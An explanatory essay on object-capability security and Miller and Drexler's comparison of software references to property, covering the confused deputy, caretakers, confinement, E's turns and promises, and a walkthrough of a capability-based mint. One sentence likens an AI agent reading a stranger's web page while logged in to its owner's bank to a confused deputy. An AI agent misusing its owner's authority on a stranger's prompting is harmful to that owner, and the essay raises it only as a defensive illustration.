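# Object capabilities as property rights for economies of software agents

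## What is an object capability?

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a piece of running software and carries the right to use it. The software is called an object in the usual programming sense, a bundle of code and private data that responds to messages, and it may be a file, a printer, a bank account or a whole application. A program can send messages directly to an object only if it holds a reference to it, no matter who runs the program. Researchers developed the idea in the 1960s to protect programs that shared one machine. From the 1980s, the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and several colleagues compared these references to property and proposed that programs belonging to strangers could trade them.

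The word "capability" misleads people because here it means something a program holds, not something it can do. In a plain-language introduction, Habitat Chronicles (2017) directs readers to the underlying ideas rather than the word. It attributes some of the resistance to capabilities to academic tribalism and some to engineers' wariness of novelty. That is an insider's view, and at least one of the technical objections was correct about the systems it described.

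### The confused deputy

The standard illustration is a mishap in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) presents it as a nearly true story. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write to any file in its own directory.

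The company's billing file sat in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds none that works. The compiler could refuse any output file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate files there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. The compiler could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would hold more. The output code was correct until somebody other than its programmers granted the license. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state which of its two authorities it was using. Some applications soon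 needed more than two, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler acting for two parties and being unable to keep their authority separate. A confused deputy is a program that one party tricks into misusing authority that another party gave it. An AI agent that reads a stranger's web page while logged in to its owner's bank can be tricked in the same way.

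Tymshare's system protected files much as Unix does. Such systems keep an access control list with each resource, recording who may do what to it. A program requests a file by name, and the system looks up who is asking. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority, meaning that the program uses a right without selecting it. The compiler could not specify that a file should be opened on the user's authority, because a request contained only a name.

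With capabilities, the compiler starts out holding a reference to the statistics file, and the user gives it a reference to the output file. The compiler writes to each file through the reference meant for that purpose. A user who has no right to the billing file has no reference to it to hand over, so nobody needs to check a name. The model gives a careful programmer a way to keep references separate, but as Miller and colleagues concede, a program that collects references from several parties and tries them all until one works can still be fooled.

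Ordinary Unix already contains most of the remedy. In a UT Austin lecture on the same story, *The Confused Deputy*, a separate launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, the number a running program uses to refer to an open file. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) compares two commands that copy a file. "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives cp two strings, so cp must be able to open any file its user might name, and it has to run with all of the user's authority over files. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files and passes them to cat, which needs access to no others, although on today's systems it still runs with all of the user's authority. The aim of giving each component only the authority its task requires is called least authority. Under least authority, a game of Solitaire should be able to draw in its window, receive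 clicks and perhaps save one file. On the systems Miller and Shapiro describe, it could also read its user's mail.

### How references spread

All of this depends on strict rules about how a program comes to hold a reference. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis that remains the fullest statement of the model, allows four. By convention the objects have human names. Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in these ways:

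- **Initial conditions.** Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- **Parenthood.** Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to the new object.
- **Endowment.** Alice, who holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob with that reference built in.
- **Introduction.** Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol.

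Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity", and the argument for it is a short induction. Suppose two groups of objects have no references between them in either direction. If an object creates another, the new object starts with references only to its creator and to whatever the creator gave it, all in the same group. If an object sends a message, it must already hold a reference to the recipient and every reference it includes, so these are all in the same group too. No permitted step can therefore create the first reference between the groups. This means one can check whether an untrusted program could ever reach a given file by looking for a chain of references between them. If there is none, the program can't reach the file, whatever code it contains.

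This argument holds only if the programming language forbids a few things. C++ doesn't meet this requirement because a program can forge a reference by turning an integer into a pointer. Standard Java doesn't either, because it has global variables that any object can change, and two objects can use them to communicate without holding references to each other.

### A file, a wrapper and a switch

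Suppose Alice holds a reference to a file and wants to let Bob read it for a while, but not write to it. The JavaScript code below gives him that access. It uses the function `def` to make an object tamper-proof, so that Bob cannot replace its methods. *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, 2013) describes the secure JavaScript library that `def` comes from.

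```
const makeReader = (file) => {
  let enabled = true;
  const reader = def({
    read: () => {
      if (!enabled) { throw new Error("disabled"); }
      return file.read();
    }
  });
  const gate = def({
    disable: () => { enabled = false; }
  });
  return [reader, gate];
};

const [reader, gate] = makeReader(file);  // Alice keeps file and gate
bob.review(reader);                       // Bob receives only reader
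gate.disable();                           // some time later
```

The variables `file` and `enabled` live inside `makeReader`. The two objects created there can use them, and outside code can reach them only through those objects' methods. Programmers call this encapsulation, and they valued it long before anyone thought of it as security. Bob can only call `read`, because `reader` has no other method. Alice has derived a weaker capability from a stronger one, which is called attenuation, without needing an administrator or any special feature of the file. After Alice calls `disable`, Bob still holds `reader`, but every further call to it fails. If Bob had passed `reader` to a third object, Ted, then Ted's access would have ended at the same moment.

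Bob keeps any text already read, since no mechanism of this kind recalls information. If `read` returned an object from which Bob could get a direct reference to the file, the switch would not control access through that reference. For such cases Miller gives a more complex pattern, the membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it in either direction and disables all the wrappers together. The simple version, the caretaker, goes back to a 1974 thesis at MIT by the computer scientist D. D. Redell.

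### Permission and authority

Bob could find out what was in the file without ever having a reference to it. Miller distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is the right to act directly on an object, and Bob had permission only on `reader`. Authority covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through the behavior of other objects it can reach, so Bob had authority to read the file.

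The difference matters to anyone who audits a system. Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. A list of permissions on the file would include Alice and `reader` but omit Bob, because Alice prudently gave him a restricted wrapper instead of the file itself. The list therefore becomes less informative as more people follow good practice.

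Authority is harder to calculate than permission, since it depends on what programs will do. Miller works with bounds instead. Write EA for the authority a program will eventually have, TA for the most it could have judging only by the pattern of references, and BA for the most it could have once the analyst also takes into account the known behavior of some of the objects in between. Then

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

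EA cannot be computed in general. TA is easy to compute and safe to rely on, but far too pessimistic: Bob is linked to `reader` and `reader` is linked to the file, so TA must allow that `reader` might hand Bob the file itself, with the right to overwrite it. BA rules that out by taking into account what `makeReader` does, but somebody has to read its dozen lines and understand them correctly. Capability systems put much of their security policy into small programs like this one, where other systems put it in tables, so a mistake in the program is a mistake in the policy. Miller answers that a faulty wrapper endangers only those who rely on it, and only up to the authority it holds.

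### Three objections

By 2003 the computer security literature contained several arguments that capabilities either added nothing or could not do essential jobs. Miller, Yee and Shapiro wrote their paper to rebut them.

Capabilities and access control lists differ in ways that the access matrix, through which students commonly meet both, does not show. The matrix, devised by Butler Lampson, is a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each resource. An access control list is a column and a capability list is a row, so the two appear to store the same facts, and some people believed they were equivalent. But the table records rights at one moment and omits the rules for changing them. It also hides which way the references point. An access control list is kept with the file and points to its users, so a program needs a separate name for the file. The Tymshare user got through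 because that name was separate from the right to use the file. Miller and colleagues add that every access control list system they knew of assigned rights to broad classes such as user accounts, never to a single running copy of a program, so one run of Solitaire could not be given fewer rights than its user has. They present this last difference as a fact about practice, and the matrix does not require it.

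A caretaker lets Alice revoke Bob's access, so another belief, that nobody can revoke a capability, is false as a general claim. It is still partly true. Nobody can take `reader` itself away from Bob, and if Alice had passed him the bare file reference, the grant would have been complete and permanent. The owner of an access control list can remove a name at any time without having planned for it, whereas Alice must plan for revocation before she hands over a capability. Programmers can make this planning routine, but it isn't automatic in the capability model.

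The most damaging objection concerned confinement, the ability to stop an untrusted program from leaking what it has been given. In 1984 W. E. Boebert described a system with two security levels, low and high. Low programs can write to the high level and high programs can read from the low level, so information should flow only upwards. But a low program also holds a capability to write to a low memory segment. It stores that capability in the segment as if it were data, and a high program reads it and uses it to write secrets to the low level. Boebert concluded that no unmodified capability machine could enforce the one-way flow, and other researchers cited the result for two decades.

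The attack works only where a program can send a capability through any channel that carries data. Nearly all capability systems separate capabilities from data, so a data channel can carry numbers and text but not references, and the low program cannot pass its capability up. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal verification of confinement for one such operating system, EROS, and an older system, KeyKOS, that had confined programs in practice. KeyKOS confined them with "factories". A customer who distrusts a software maker accepts only code from the maker, confirms that the package contains no outside references, and then starts the program with references the customer chooses. Miller and Shapiro compare the confined program to a pocket calculator with no wires coming out of it.

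Boebert was right about systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, and the 2003 paper says so. The defense also covers only overt channels. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert ones, such as signaling by varying response time, so a confined program may still be able to leak information to a cooperating program on the same processor.

### Turns, promises and eventual sends

References determine which objects may call which others, but a permitted call can still do harm if it arrives at the wrong time. Suppose an object is telling five listeners that a balance has changed, and the second listener immediately changes the balance again. The object tells all five the newer balance, then resumes the interrupted loop and tells the last three the old one. Miller, Tribble and Shapiro call this plan interference in *Concurrency Among Strangers* (2005): one party's steps disrupt another's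 half-finished steps. They note that malice can cause it too. Miller's language E addresses the problem by processing each message to completion, in a unit of work called a turn, before starting the next. Within a turn, an object may call its neighbors immediately or use an eventual send, which queues the message for a later turn and gives the sender a promise, a placeholder for the answer. The promise is later fulfilled with a value or rejected with an error. If the object notifies its listeners by eventual sends, none of them can act until it has finished. Objects on different machines can communicate only by eventual sends. Since no program stops to wait while holding a lock, two programs cannot deadlock in the classic way. A turn can still run forever. Conditions may also change between turns, so the programmer has to recheck whatever an earlier turn established.

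### Across a network

Inside one machine, the operating system or the language ensures that nobody can forge a reference. Between machines there is no such guarantee, because any machine can send any bits, so capability protocols rely on numbers too long to guess. In E's protocol, which Miller describes in detail, each group of objects has a cryptographic key pair, and each object that outsiders may use has a long random "Swiss number", named after the bank accounts. When Alice on one machine introduces Bob on a second to Carol on a third, Alice's machine sends Bob's a fingerprint of the public key for Carol's machine, a list of network addresses where that machine might be, and Carol's Swiss number. Bob's machine contacts an address, requires the machine there to prove that it holds the matching private key, sets up an encrypted connection, and only then reveals the Swiss number. The JavaScript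 version can put a similar secret at the end of a web address.

This protects the holder of a reference against impostors and guessers, but some guarantees weaken. Because a secret number is a string of bits, two machines that can exchange data can also exchange capabilities. Boebert's attack therefore works again, and Miller grants that nothing can prevent it. Cryptography alone also cannot verify that a distant machine runs untrusted code in a sealed box. Revocation also becomes less reliable. If Alice places the wrapper on Carol's machine to reduce traffic, a broken connection can block her order to disable it. Miller's fix is a dead man's switch, which cuts Bob off whenever the wrapper has been disconnected from Alice for longer than a set time.

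Much confusion about capabilities comes from treating these cases as the same. In *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list exchange between Karp and Miller (2026), Miller still used the 2003 paper's classification of access control models and insisted on separating the model from the material that implements it.

### Where the model came from

As Henry Levy recounts in *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in the design of a hypothetical operating system, though machines from Burroughs and Rice University had already used similar ways of addressing memory. In the MIT design, each computation ran with a list of capabilities and could use only what was on the list. KeyKOS, on which Hardy worked, was an entire operating system built on capabilities. Hardy reports that it was smaller than comparable systems with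 access lists because one mechanism replaced so many others. Designers of programming languages reached the same rules from a different starting point. Carl Hewitt's Actors, a model of computation from 1973, already had objects that acted only by sending messages along references. Joule, in the 1990s, was one of the languages that led to E. E began at a company named Electric Communities, whose board released it as open source when the company's business plans changed. Later projects removed the parts of popular languages that broke the rules. Joe-E did this for Java, and Caja and Secure EcmaScript did it for JavaScript. Secure EcmaScript freezes every built-in object that a program can reach by default, so imported code can affect the outside world only through references that someone has given it. In their JavaScript paper, Miller and colleagues write that much of the design of this platform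 and its predecessors came from asking what a programmer would need to express a contract simply.

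## Why did its designers compare references to property?

The comparison with property began with a common kind of bug. Two parts of a program use the same data, each is written as if nothing else will change it, and then one of them does. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and K. Eric Drexler, an engineer better known for his writing on nanotechnology, retell the history of programming around this problem. They compare the first programs to Robinson Crusoe because one person could manage everything in them, and larger programs to households and then bureaucracies. In these larger programs, one routine would change data that another relied on, and programmers responded with encapsulation.

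Suppose a calendar program keeps a list of appointments in date order, with the next one at the top. If an email program can write to the same list, it may add tomorrow's meeting at the bottom, and the calendar will miss it. Encapsulation makes the list private to a calendar object. The email program has to call that object to add the meeting, and the object puts it in the right place. The calendar's programmer can rely on the order of the list, and can later replace the list with something faster, without knowing which other programs exist.

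The economist Friedrich Hayek had defended private property on similar grounds. He argued that nobody knows enough to plan the use of everything in a society, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. If each person controls a known range of things that others may not disturb, each can plan using what they know. Miller and Drexler rewrite a sentence that Hayek wrote in 1960 about individuals so that it describes software objects, and conclude that computer science "has reinvented the notion of property rights".

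*Miller & Shapiro on Hayek's market* (2005), a draft introduction to *Concurrency Among Strangers* published on the blog Financial Cryptography, compares objects to property owners. An object's methods correspond to the owner's plans, and its private data to the owner's resources. Protection is more valuable for programs than for people because, as the draft points out, a person can usually improvise when a plan goes wrong, while a program can do only what its programmer provided for. Each possible interference is therefore another case to write code for.

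Until the late 1980s, encapsulation mostly protected honest programmers from each other's mistakes. Miller and Drexler proposed "agoric" systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs with different owners would charge one another for services. Encapsulation would then have to protect against malice too. If one program could read another's code, it could steal that code, and writing good code would no longer pay. If it could alter the code, nobody could predict what the altered program would do. The rules on references also control access. A small object can accept a message without checking the sender's credentials, because its creator has already decided who gets a reference to it. Property also gives people a reason to make an effort by letting them keep what they earn. In 1988, Miller and Drexler expected encapsulation to serve this function too, but said that protecting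 plans had been the only motive for it so far.

### What an interface adds

An object that nobody can disturb is of no use until others can send it requests. Tulloh and Miller (2006) explain this side of coordination in *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* by drawing on Ludwig Lachmann, an economist of the same Austrian school as Hayek. Lachmann called property and contract fundamental institutions, which hardly ever change. He called post offices, banks and the like secondary institutions, which people create and alter all the time. People plan around a post office while knowing almost nothing about how it works. Tulloh and Miller identify secondary institutions with what programmers call abstraction boundaries, or interfaces. An interface is the set of requests that an object accepts, and it hides how the object carries them out.

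Tulloh illustrates the point in *Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions* (2018), an essay for the online forum Liberty Matters. Claire wants to send her mother a birthday card, and Paul happens to specialize in delivering birthday cards from Claire to Claire's mother. Both plans succeed if they meet, but fail if Claire decides to write to her sister instead. A post office replaces this arrangement with a sender, an envelope and an address. Claire can then write to anyone for any reason, and the post office can switch from trains to planes without telling her.

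In a later paper, *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order*, Tulloh and Miller use software to explain economics by matching the stages of building a program to features of an economy. Splitting the program into tasks corresponds to the division of labor, encapsulation to separately owned property, interfaces to secondary institutions, and combining the parts to the coordination of people's plans. They observe that economists tend to treat hidden information as a problem, whereas programmers hide information on purpose, because a provider can freely change whatever its clients cannot see. In *Some Final Thoughts on Secondary Institutions* (2018), Tulloh adds that people coordinate more easily when they know more about each other's actions, but plans that depend on details fail when the details change.

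The comparison is also ambiguous, as the post office example shows. In the 1988 argument, the object is the owner and its private data is the property. A program that holds a reference to the object doesn't own that data and can only make the requests that the interface allows, much as Claire can post a letter without owning the post office. If the reference is also property, it is a different kind, closer to a right to be served.

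### The commons

In their 2013 JavaScript paper, Miller and colleagues treat the reference itself as the thing a program owns. They call it a kind of electronic right, or eright, and list three respects in which it resembles property. A program that has the reference needs nothing else to use it, decides when to use it, and may pass it on.

The designers' argument starts with data that any part of a system can change. They describe such data as a commons, like a shared pasture where each herder gains by adding another animal, and the herders keep adding them until the grass is gone. The comparison is loose because reading data doesn't use it up. The harm is that no part of the system can rely on the data, since any other part may change it.

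According to Miller and colleagues, societies have found two ways out of this tragedy. One is governance, in which a group keeps outsiders away and regulates how each member uses the resource. The other is property, in which people divide the resource among owners and agree on general rules for trading the parts. They count access control lists as governance, along with the firewalls and antivirus programs that guard the perimeter, and they count capabilities as property.

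The distinction comes from the legal scholar Henry Smith, who drew it differently. *Exclusion versus Governance* (2002) describes the two strategies as ends of a spectrum of ways to define property rights. The exclusion strategy uses a crude signal, such as a boundary, and leaves all further decisions to the owner. Someone walking through a parking lot knows not to take any of the cars, and doesn't need to know who owns them or what the owners plan to do with them. The governance strategy specifies particular uses by particular people. *Information Costs in Property, Intellectual Property, and Organizations* (2008) gives the example of herdsmen who may each graze a certain number of animals for a certain time. Trespass law is mostly exclusion, while nuisance law, which deals with smells and similar conflicts between neighbors, contains much more governance.

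By this measure, the two kinds of computer security are more alike than Miller and colleagues suggest. An access list that lets one account do anything with a file is close to exclusion. The `reader` that Alice gave Bob allows one operation until she switches it off, which is detailed governance, although Alice can impose it without an administrator. Capability systems use both exclusion and governance, and they differ from access-list systems mainly in who writes the rules.

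Smith does support the broader comparison. He explains property as a form of modularity, with software as one of his examples. A boundary shows strangers that they must keep out and hides everything else from them, so decisions on one side seldom affect the other. Smith, a property lawyer, thus reached much the same explanation as the programmers. Their agreement is weaker evidence because both sides had read Hayek and Herbert Simon, the theorist of modular systems.

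### Acquisition, transfer and protection

Miller and colleagues then map capabilities onto private law as a whole. Following the legal scholar Richard Epstein, they say that property law governs how people first acquire rights, contract law governs how they transfer them, and tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass, protects those rights from interference. In software, object creation corresponds to property law, message passing to contract law, and encapsulation to tort law.

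Treating creation as acquisition explains where rights come from without a registry, because every holder's right to use a new object traces back to the object's creator. It also explains why least authority is easy to achieve in these systems, since the creator decides what each new object starts with. It can't explain who should hold the references that already exist when the system starts, much like the old problem of who owned land before the first sale.

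Message passing requires consent, because Alice has to choose to introduce Bob to Carol. Calling this a "contract" overstates it, however, since Alice promises nothing and receives nothing in return. The transfer also has no terms. In his thesis, Miller says Bob receives a perpetual and unconditional ability to use Carol's public operations, unless Alice puts a wrapper between them. If the parties want a deadline or a price, somebody has to write a program that imposes it.

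Encapsulation prevents trespass by putting an object's private data out of reach, whereas a court can award damages only after a trespass has happened. Miller and Drexler saw this as an opportunity, because a computer system can make its rules into real constraints, while a legal system can only penalize people who break them. But tort law also covers harm that crosses no boundary in the ordinary sense, such as a neighbor's noise, and encapsulation offers no equivalent protection. A client can still keep sending pointless requests through an object's public interface. The JavaScript paper's answer is "defensive consistency", which means that a programmer should write each object so that it keeps its data in order and serves its well-behaved clients correctly, whatever its other clients do. Programmers have to do this themselves, because the reference rules don't enforce it.

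### Sharing is the default

When Alice sends Bob a reference, she keeps her own and both can use the object, whereas someone who sells a car no longer has it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that in computing, "sharing is easy, but exclusivity is hard." In the physical world, they write, exclusive control is the normal condition, and people need elaborate law to share things, through partnerships, corporations and easements.

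This weakens the comparison, because many legal theorists, Smith among them, put the right to exclude others at the center of property. A program needs a reference to use an object, but holding one gives it no control over the other holders. Bob can't tell from his reference how many others exist, and any of their holders may hand out more. Sharing an object can also recreate the commons on a smaller scale. If ten programs hold references to one calendar object, they can't corrupt its list, but any of them can cancel a meeting that another relies on.

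The authors reply that programmers can build exclusive rights on top of shareable references, with the help of a party that tracks who holds what. In *Scarce Objects*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo likewise treats scarcity as something designers must add. He wants software objects that cross trust boundaries to be conserved, as physical things are, and to have clearly defined property rights. These are reasonable engineering answers, but they imply that a bare reference lacks the exclusivity that ordinary property has from the start.

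### Processor time and memory

Suppose two companies' programs share a processor under a round-robin scheduler, which gives each running process an equal turn. Each company runs one process and gets half the time. The second company then starts eight more, so the first company's process is now one of ten and gets a tenth of the time. Nobody has used a reference without permission, and the first company's data is intact.

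Miller and Drexler used round-robin scheduling as their example of a commons. It resembles a common pasture more closely than shared data does, because processor time can run out. Memory can also run out when a program fills it.

The 1988 answer was to extend ownership to the machine. Objects would own slices of processor time and blocks of memory and could sell them to each other. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, describes opening strategies for such a market. Processes bid for time in an auction, and their bids can rise automatically until the scheduler accepts them. Objects pay retainers to the objects they want to keep in memory, which use the money to pay rent, and the system evicts any that can't pay. Prices would then guide ordinary programming decisions. For example, a program should store a result for reuse, instead of computing it again each time, whenever

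cost of storage per hour < requests per hour × cost of computing it once.

If memory becomes scarce, its price rises, and programs discard the stored results that save them the least.

Miller and Drexler called these strategies a proof of concept, or at least strong evidence for one, and warned of possible instabilities. They also listed resource accounting as an open problem. They knew of no language for open systems that let programs own and trade processor time and memory while keeping its rules uniform. An operating system design by the computer scientist Yeshayahu Artsy had come closer by letting programs trade time slices outside the system's protected core, but it did not yet extend to networks. Twenty-five years later, the mapping onto property, contract and tort still did not cover processor time or memory. The capability model allows references to objects that represent a share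 of the machine, so designers can fill this gap. Until they do, encapsulation can stop other objects from tampering with an object's internal state, but not from using up the processor time and memory it needs.

Smith describes a similar mixture in the open fields of medieval and early modern villages, where families owned separate strips of cropland but grazed their sheep over the whole field after the harvest. A shepherd could direct the manure to his own strip and the trampling to his neighbors'. Smith argues that villagers kept their strips narrow and scattered because this made such favoritism too difficult to be worthwhile. They had private property but still needed to govern what they shared.

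### Where governance succeeds

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had managed shared pastures and irrigation water for generations without dividing them into private plots or handing them to the state. Miller and colleagues cite the book and accept that governance has worked in many situations. But they argue that it tends to break down as complexity grows, because with more users and kinds of use, the perimeter can't withstand the demand for access and administrators can't update the lists quickly enough.

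The mechanism is plausible, and waiting for an IT department to grant access to a folder is a small example of it. But Miller and colleagues offer no measurements, and the theory they borrowed can support either exclusion or governance. The economist Harold Demsetz had argued that people create property rights when a resource becomes valuable enough to justify the trouble. Smith revised this thesis, arguing that rising value can lead to more governance as well as more exclusion, because detailed rules are worth the effort when the stakes are high. Ostrom's communities are also a poor match for access control lists, because her herders and farmers largely made and policed their own rules, while the users of a corporate file server seldom write its access list. Her cases show that shared control can last, but they provide little evidence about how well a distant administrator will do.

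Miller and Drexler expected some central direction to remain alongside property. They drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist alongside markets because each market transaction has a cost. For a very small object, keeping accounts would cost more than the trade could gain. Miller and Drexler therefore predicted that small objects would group into "firms" that trade with the outside and use simpler rules within.

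### Analogy or identity

The claim that computer science had "reinvented" property is the boldest version of the comparison. The same 1988 paper calls the concrete parallels between the two kinds of economy rough, and proposes importing economic ideas "at least on a trial basis". In *Concurrency Among Strangers* (2005), the comparison appears only in a footnote, which says that encapsulation "parallels" Hayek's account. In 2013, Miller and colleagues wrote that the capability approach can be seen as analogous to individual rights.

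The argument supports only the weaker wording. Property and capabilities both divide control so that people can avoid ruining plans they don't know about, and both let people transfer control by consent. These similarities give programmers a good reason to study how property works, but they don't make a reference a form of property. An owner also has a claim that other people are bound to respect, while the holder of a reference has only the power to send messages. If Carol's machine stops answering, Bob's reference becomes useless, and the model has no rule that would make this a wrong against him.

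Hayek's argument is also weaker when the owners are programs. People often defend private property as something owed to its owner, but Miller and Drexler write that there is no moral argument for protecting the freedom or dignity of simple programs. They would give an object its own sphere only because the people who write and use software get better results that way, a claim that has to be tested by experiment.

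## How can a reference become money?

A bare reference can't serve as payment because Alice keeps a copy of any reference she sends, and Bob won't consider himself paid while she can still spend the same money. In their 2013 JavaScript paper, Miller and colleagues list four differences between references and money. References are shareable, while money is exclusive. A reference is specific because it leads to one object, while money is fungible, so one dollar is as good as another. An object is opaque, meaning its clients can't be sure how it will respond, but Bob has to be able to measure what he received. A reference is exercisable, meaning its holder can do something with it, while money is symbolic and has value only in exchange.

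ERights' *Smart Contracts*, a page on the E language's website, says that a capability lacks two features of a tradable right: exclusive transfer, and a way for a third party to check what is on offer. The page describes a small protocol that adds both, and that can also make the right to call a particular object exclusively transferable. That right is exclusive like money but can be exercised like a reference, so the four differences don't all have to occur together.

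Both designs add an issuer, a party whose records define who holds how much money, as a bank's records do for deposits. Customers hold references to purses. Each purse is an object at the issuer that contains a quantity of one currency.

### The mint, line by line

The code below follows the 2013 version, with some names changed and the lines renumbered. `Nat` returns its argument if it is a non-negative integer that JavaScript can represent exactly, and otherwise throws an error. A `WeakMap` is a table keyed by object identity.

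```
 1  const makeMint = () => {
 2    const table = new WeakMap();
 3    const mint = (balance) => {
 4      const purse = def({
 5        getBalance: () => balance,
 6        makePurse: () => mint(0),
 7        deposit: (amount, sourceP) =>
 8          Q(sourceP).then((source) => {
 9            Nat(balance + amount);
10            table.get(source)(Nat(amount));
11            balance += amount;
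12          })
13      });
14      const decrement = (amount) => { balance = Nat(balance - amount); };
15      table.set(purse, decrement);
16      return purse;
17    };
18    return mint;
19  };
```

Each call to `makeMint` creates one currency, with its own private table (line 2) and its own `mint` function (line 3). Calling `mint(100)` creates a purse holding 100 new units, so the bank keeps `mint` to itself. A customer with a reference to a purse can read its balance, make an empty purse of the same currency, or deposit money into it from another purse. Line 14 defines the function that takes money out of the purse. It isn't one of the purse's methods, so customers can't call it. Line 15 stores it in the table, where the other purses of that currency can look it up.

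The deposit is a request to the purse that receives the money. Line 8 waits until the promise for the source purse resolves. Line 9 checks that the new balance would be a valid number. Line 10 looks up the source purse's `decrement` function and calls it, and line 14 then checks that the source holds enough for the withdrawal. Balances change only after this check. Miller and colleagues call this the commit point. A failure before it leaves both purses unchanged, and only two assignments remain after it, neither of which can fail. Lines 9 to 11 and the call to `decrement` all run in one turn, so no other message can change a balance partway through.

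The bank's machine could still crash between the two assignments. The paper's solution was a persistence layer that saves the program's state at the end of each turn and only then releases outgoing messages. After a crash during a deposit, the bank would restart from the state before the deposit. The JavaScript version of this layer did not exist when the paper came out.

### A $10 purchase

Alice opens an account with $100 in cash. The bank calls `mint(100)` and gives her a reference to the new purse. Bob's purse already holds $25, and Alice wants to buy something from him for $10.

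| Step | Alice's main purse | Payment purse | Bob's main purse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice opens her account | $100 | – | $25 |
| Alice makes a payment purse | $100 | $0 | $25 |
| Alice deposits $10 in it | $90 | $10 | $25 |
| Alice sends Bob the payment purse with her order | $90 | $10 | $25 |
| Bob deposits $10 from it into his main purse | $90 | $0 | $35 |
| Bob releases the goods | $90 | $0 | $35 |

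When the order arrives, Alice and Bob both hold references to the payment purse, so Bob hasn't been paid yet. His deposit moves the $10 into his main purse, which Alice has no reference to. They still share the payment purse, which is now empty, and references are as shareable as before. Bob has exclusive control of the $10 because the bank subtracts it from the payment purse when adding it to his main purse, and because he doesn't share his main purse with anyone.

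Alice needs the payment purse because anyone who holds a purse can spend everything in it. If she had sent her main purse, Bob could have taken all $100. Noble, Drossopoulou and colleagues, in *Abstract Data Types in Object-Capability Systems*, note that handing out a purse risks only the money that is in it now or is added later. The bank's code contains no customer names. *Resources* (2020) notes that in blockchain programs, a map from customers to credits works like an access control list, while a credit that a customer owns and can pass on works like a capability that nobody can copy.

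### Trying to cheat the bank

Alice could send Bob a fake purse whose `getBalance` method returns a million, but Bob's program never calls that method. It attempts the deposit through Bob's own purse, and line 10 looks for the fake in the table. The fake has no entry, so the lookup returns `undefined`, and calling `undefined` as a function throws an error. Bob's promise for the deposit is then rejected, and he keeps the goods.

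She could also run `makeMint` on her own computer and create a million units of a private currency. The purses holding that currency are genuine, but they are in a different table, so the deposit fails on line 10 as well. This also protects the bank if it issues several currencies, since each has its own table.

If the payment purse is real but holds only $3, line 14 computes 3 − 10 = −7, which `Nat` rejects. The same line prevents Alice from spending the money twice if she sends Bob the purse and then quickly moves the $10 back to her main purse. The bank handles the two requests in separate turns, so whichever comes first succeeds and the other fails. Checking the balance and then releasing the goods would therefore be a mistake, because the balance could be correct when Bob reads it and zero a moment later.

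Two of the checks are necessary even though they look redundant. Bob might publish a wrapper around his purse that only accepts deposits. Without `Nat(amount)` on line 10, a customer could use the wrapper to "deposit" −$20, moving $20 from Bob's purse to the customer's. Line 9 has to check for overflow before the withdrawal, because an overflow discovered afterwards would leave the money removed from the source purse but not added to another.

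The order of the updates matters too, because line 11 adds the deposit to whatever balance remains after the withdrawal. If a programmer tidied the code by saving the result of `Nat(balance + amount)` on line 9 and storing it as the new balance on line 11, Alice could double the $100 in her main purse by depositing it into the same purse. The program would compute $200, reduce the balance to zero, and then set it to $200. The original code adds $100 to the zero balance, so the purse ends up with $100 again.

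Tallon, a different design described in *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment*, does without purses. Each coin, called a pebble, is an object with no useful behavior, and the mint keeps a set of the valid ones. A customer pays for two coffees by sending the shop six pebbles. The shop exchanges them at the mint for six new ones, which makes the customer's copies worthless. Tallon deliberately omits a method for checking whether a pebble is valid, because the payer could spend the pebble between the check and the exchange. The programs communicate only by eventual sends, while the usual examples of capability banks relied on immediate calls. In the simple version, every pebble has the same value, so paying a large sum means exchanging many objects.

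### The earlier version, with sealers

The mint first appeared in E in *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000), by Miller, Chip Morningstar and Bill Frantz. They wanted to let people write new financial contracts without designing a new cryptographic protocol for each one. They compared capabilities to the logic gates that let engineers design digital circuits without thinking about the analog electronics underneath. Their main example, which involved five mutually suspicious parties, was a covered call option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price.

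A deposit has to change the balances of two purses, but in a pure object-capability language one purse can't directly change another's balance, because each object is encapsulated separately. In ordinary Java it could, because code in a class can read and write the private fields of every object of that class. The E version instead uses a sealer and an unsealer, a matched pair of objects that the mint creates for each currency. The sealer puts an object into an opaque box that only the matching unsealer can open. Every purse has a public method, `getDecr`, that returns its decrement function in a sealed box. Anyone holding the purse can get the box, but only a purse of the same currency has the unsealer needed to use the function.

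This is an example of rights amplification, in which two references together give access that neither gives alone. Noble and colleagues compare the sealer to a public key and the unsealer to a private one. Spritely Institute's *Sealers*, documentation for a current capability library, makes the same comparison but points out that the mechanism uses no cryptography. In the JavaScript version, the purse serves as the box and the table serves as the unsealer.

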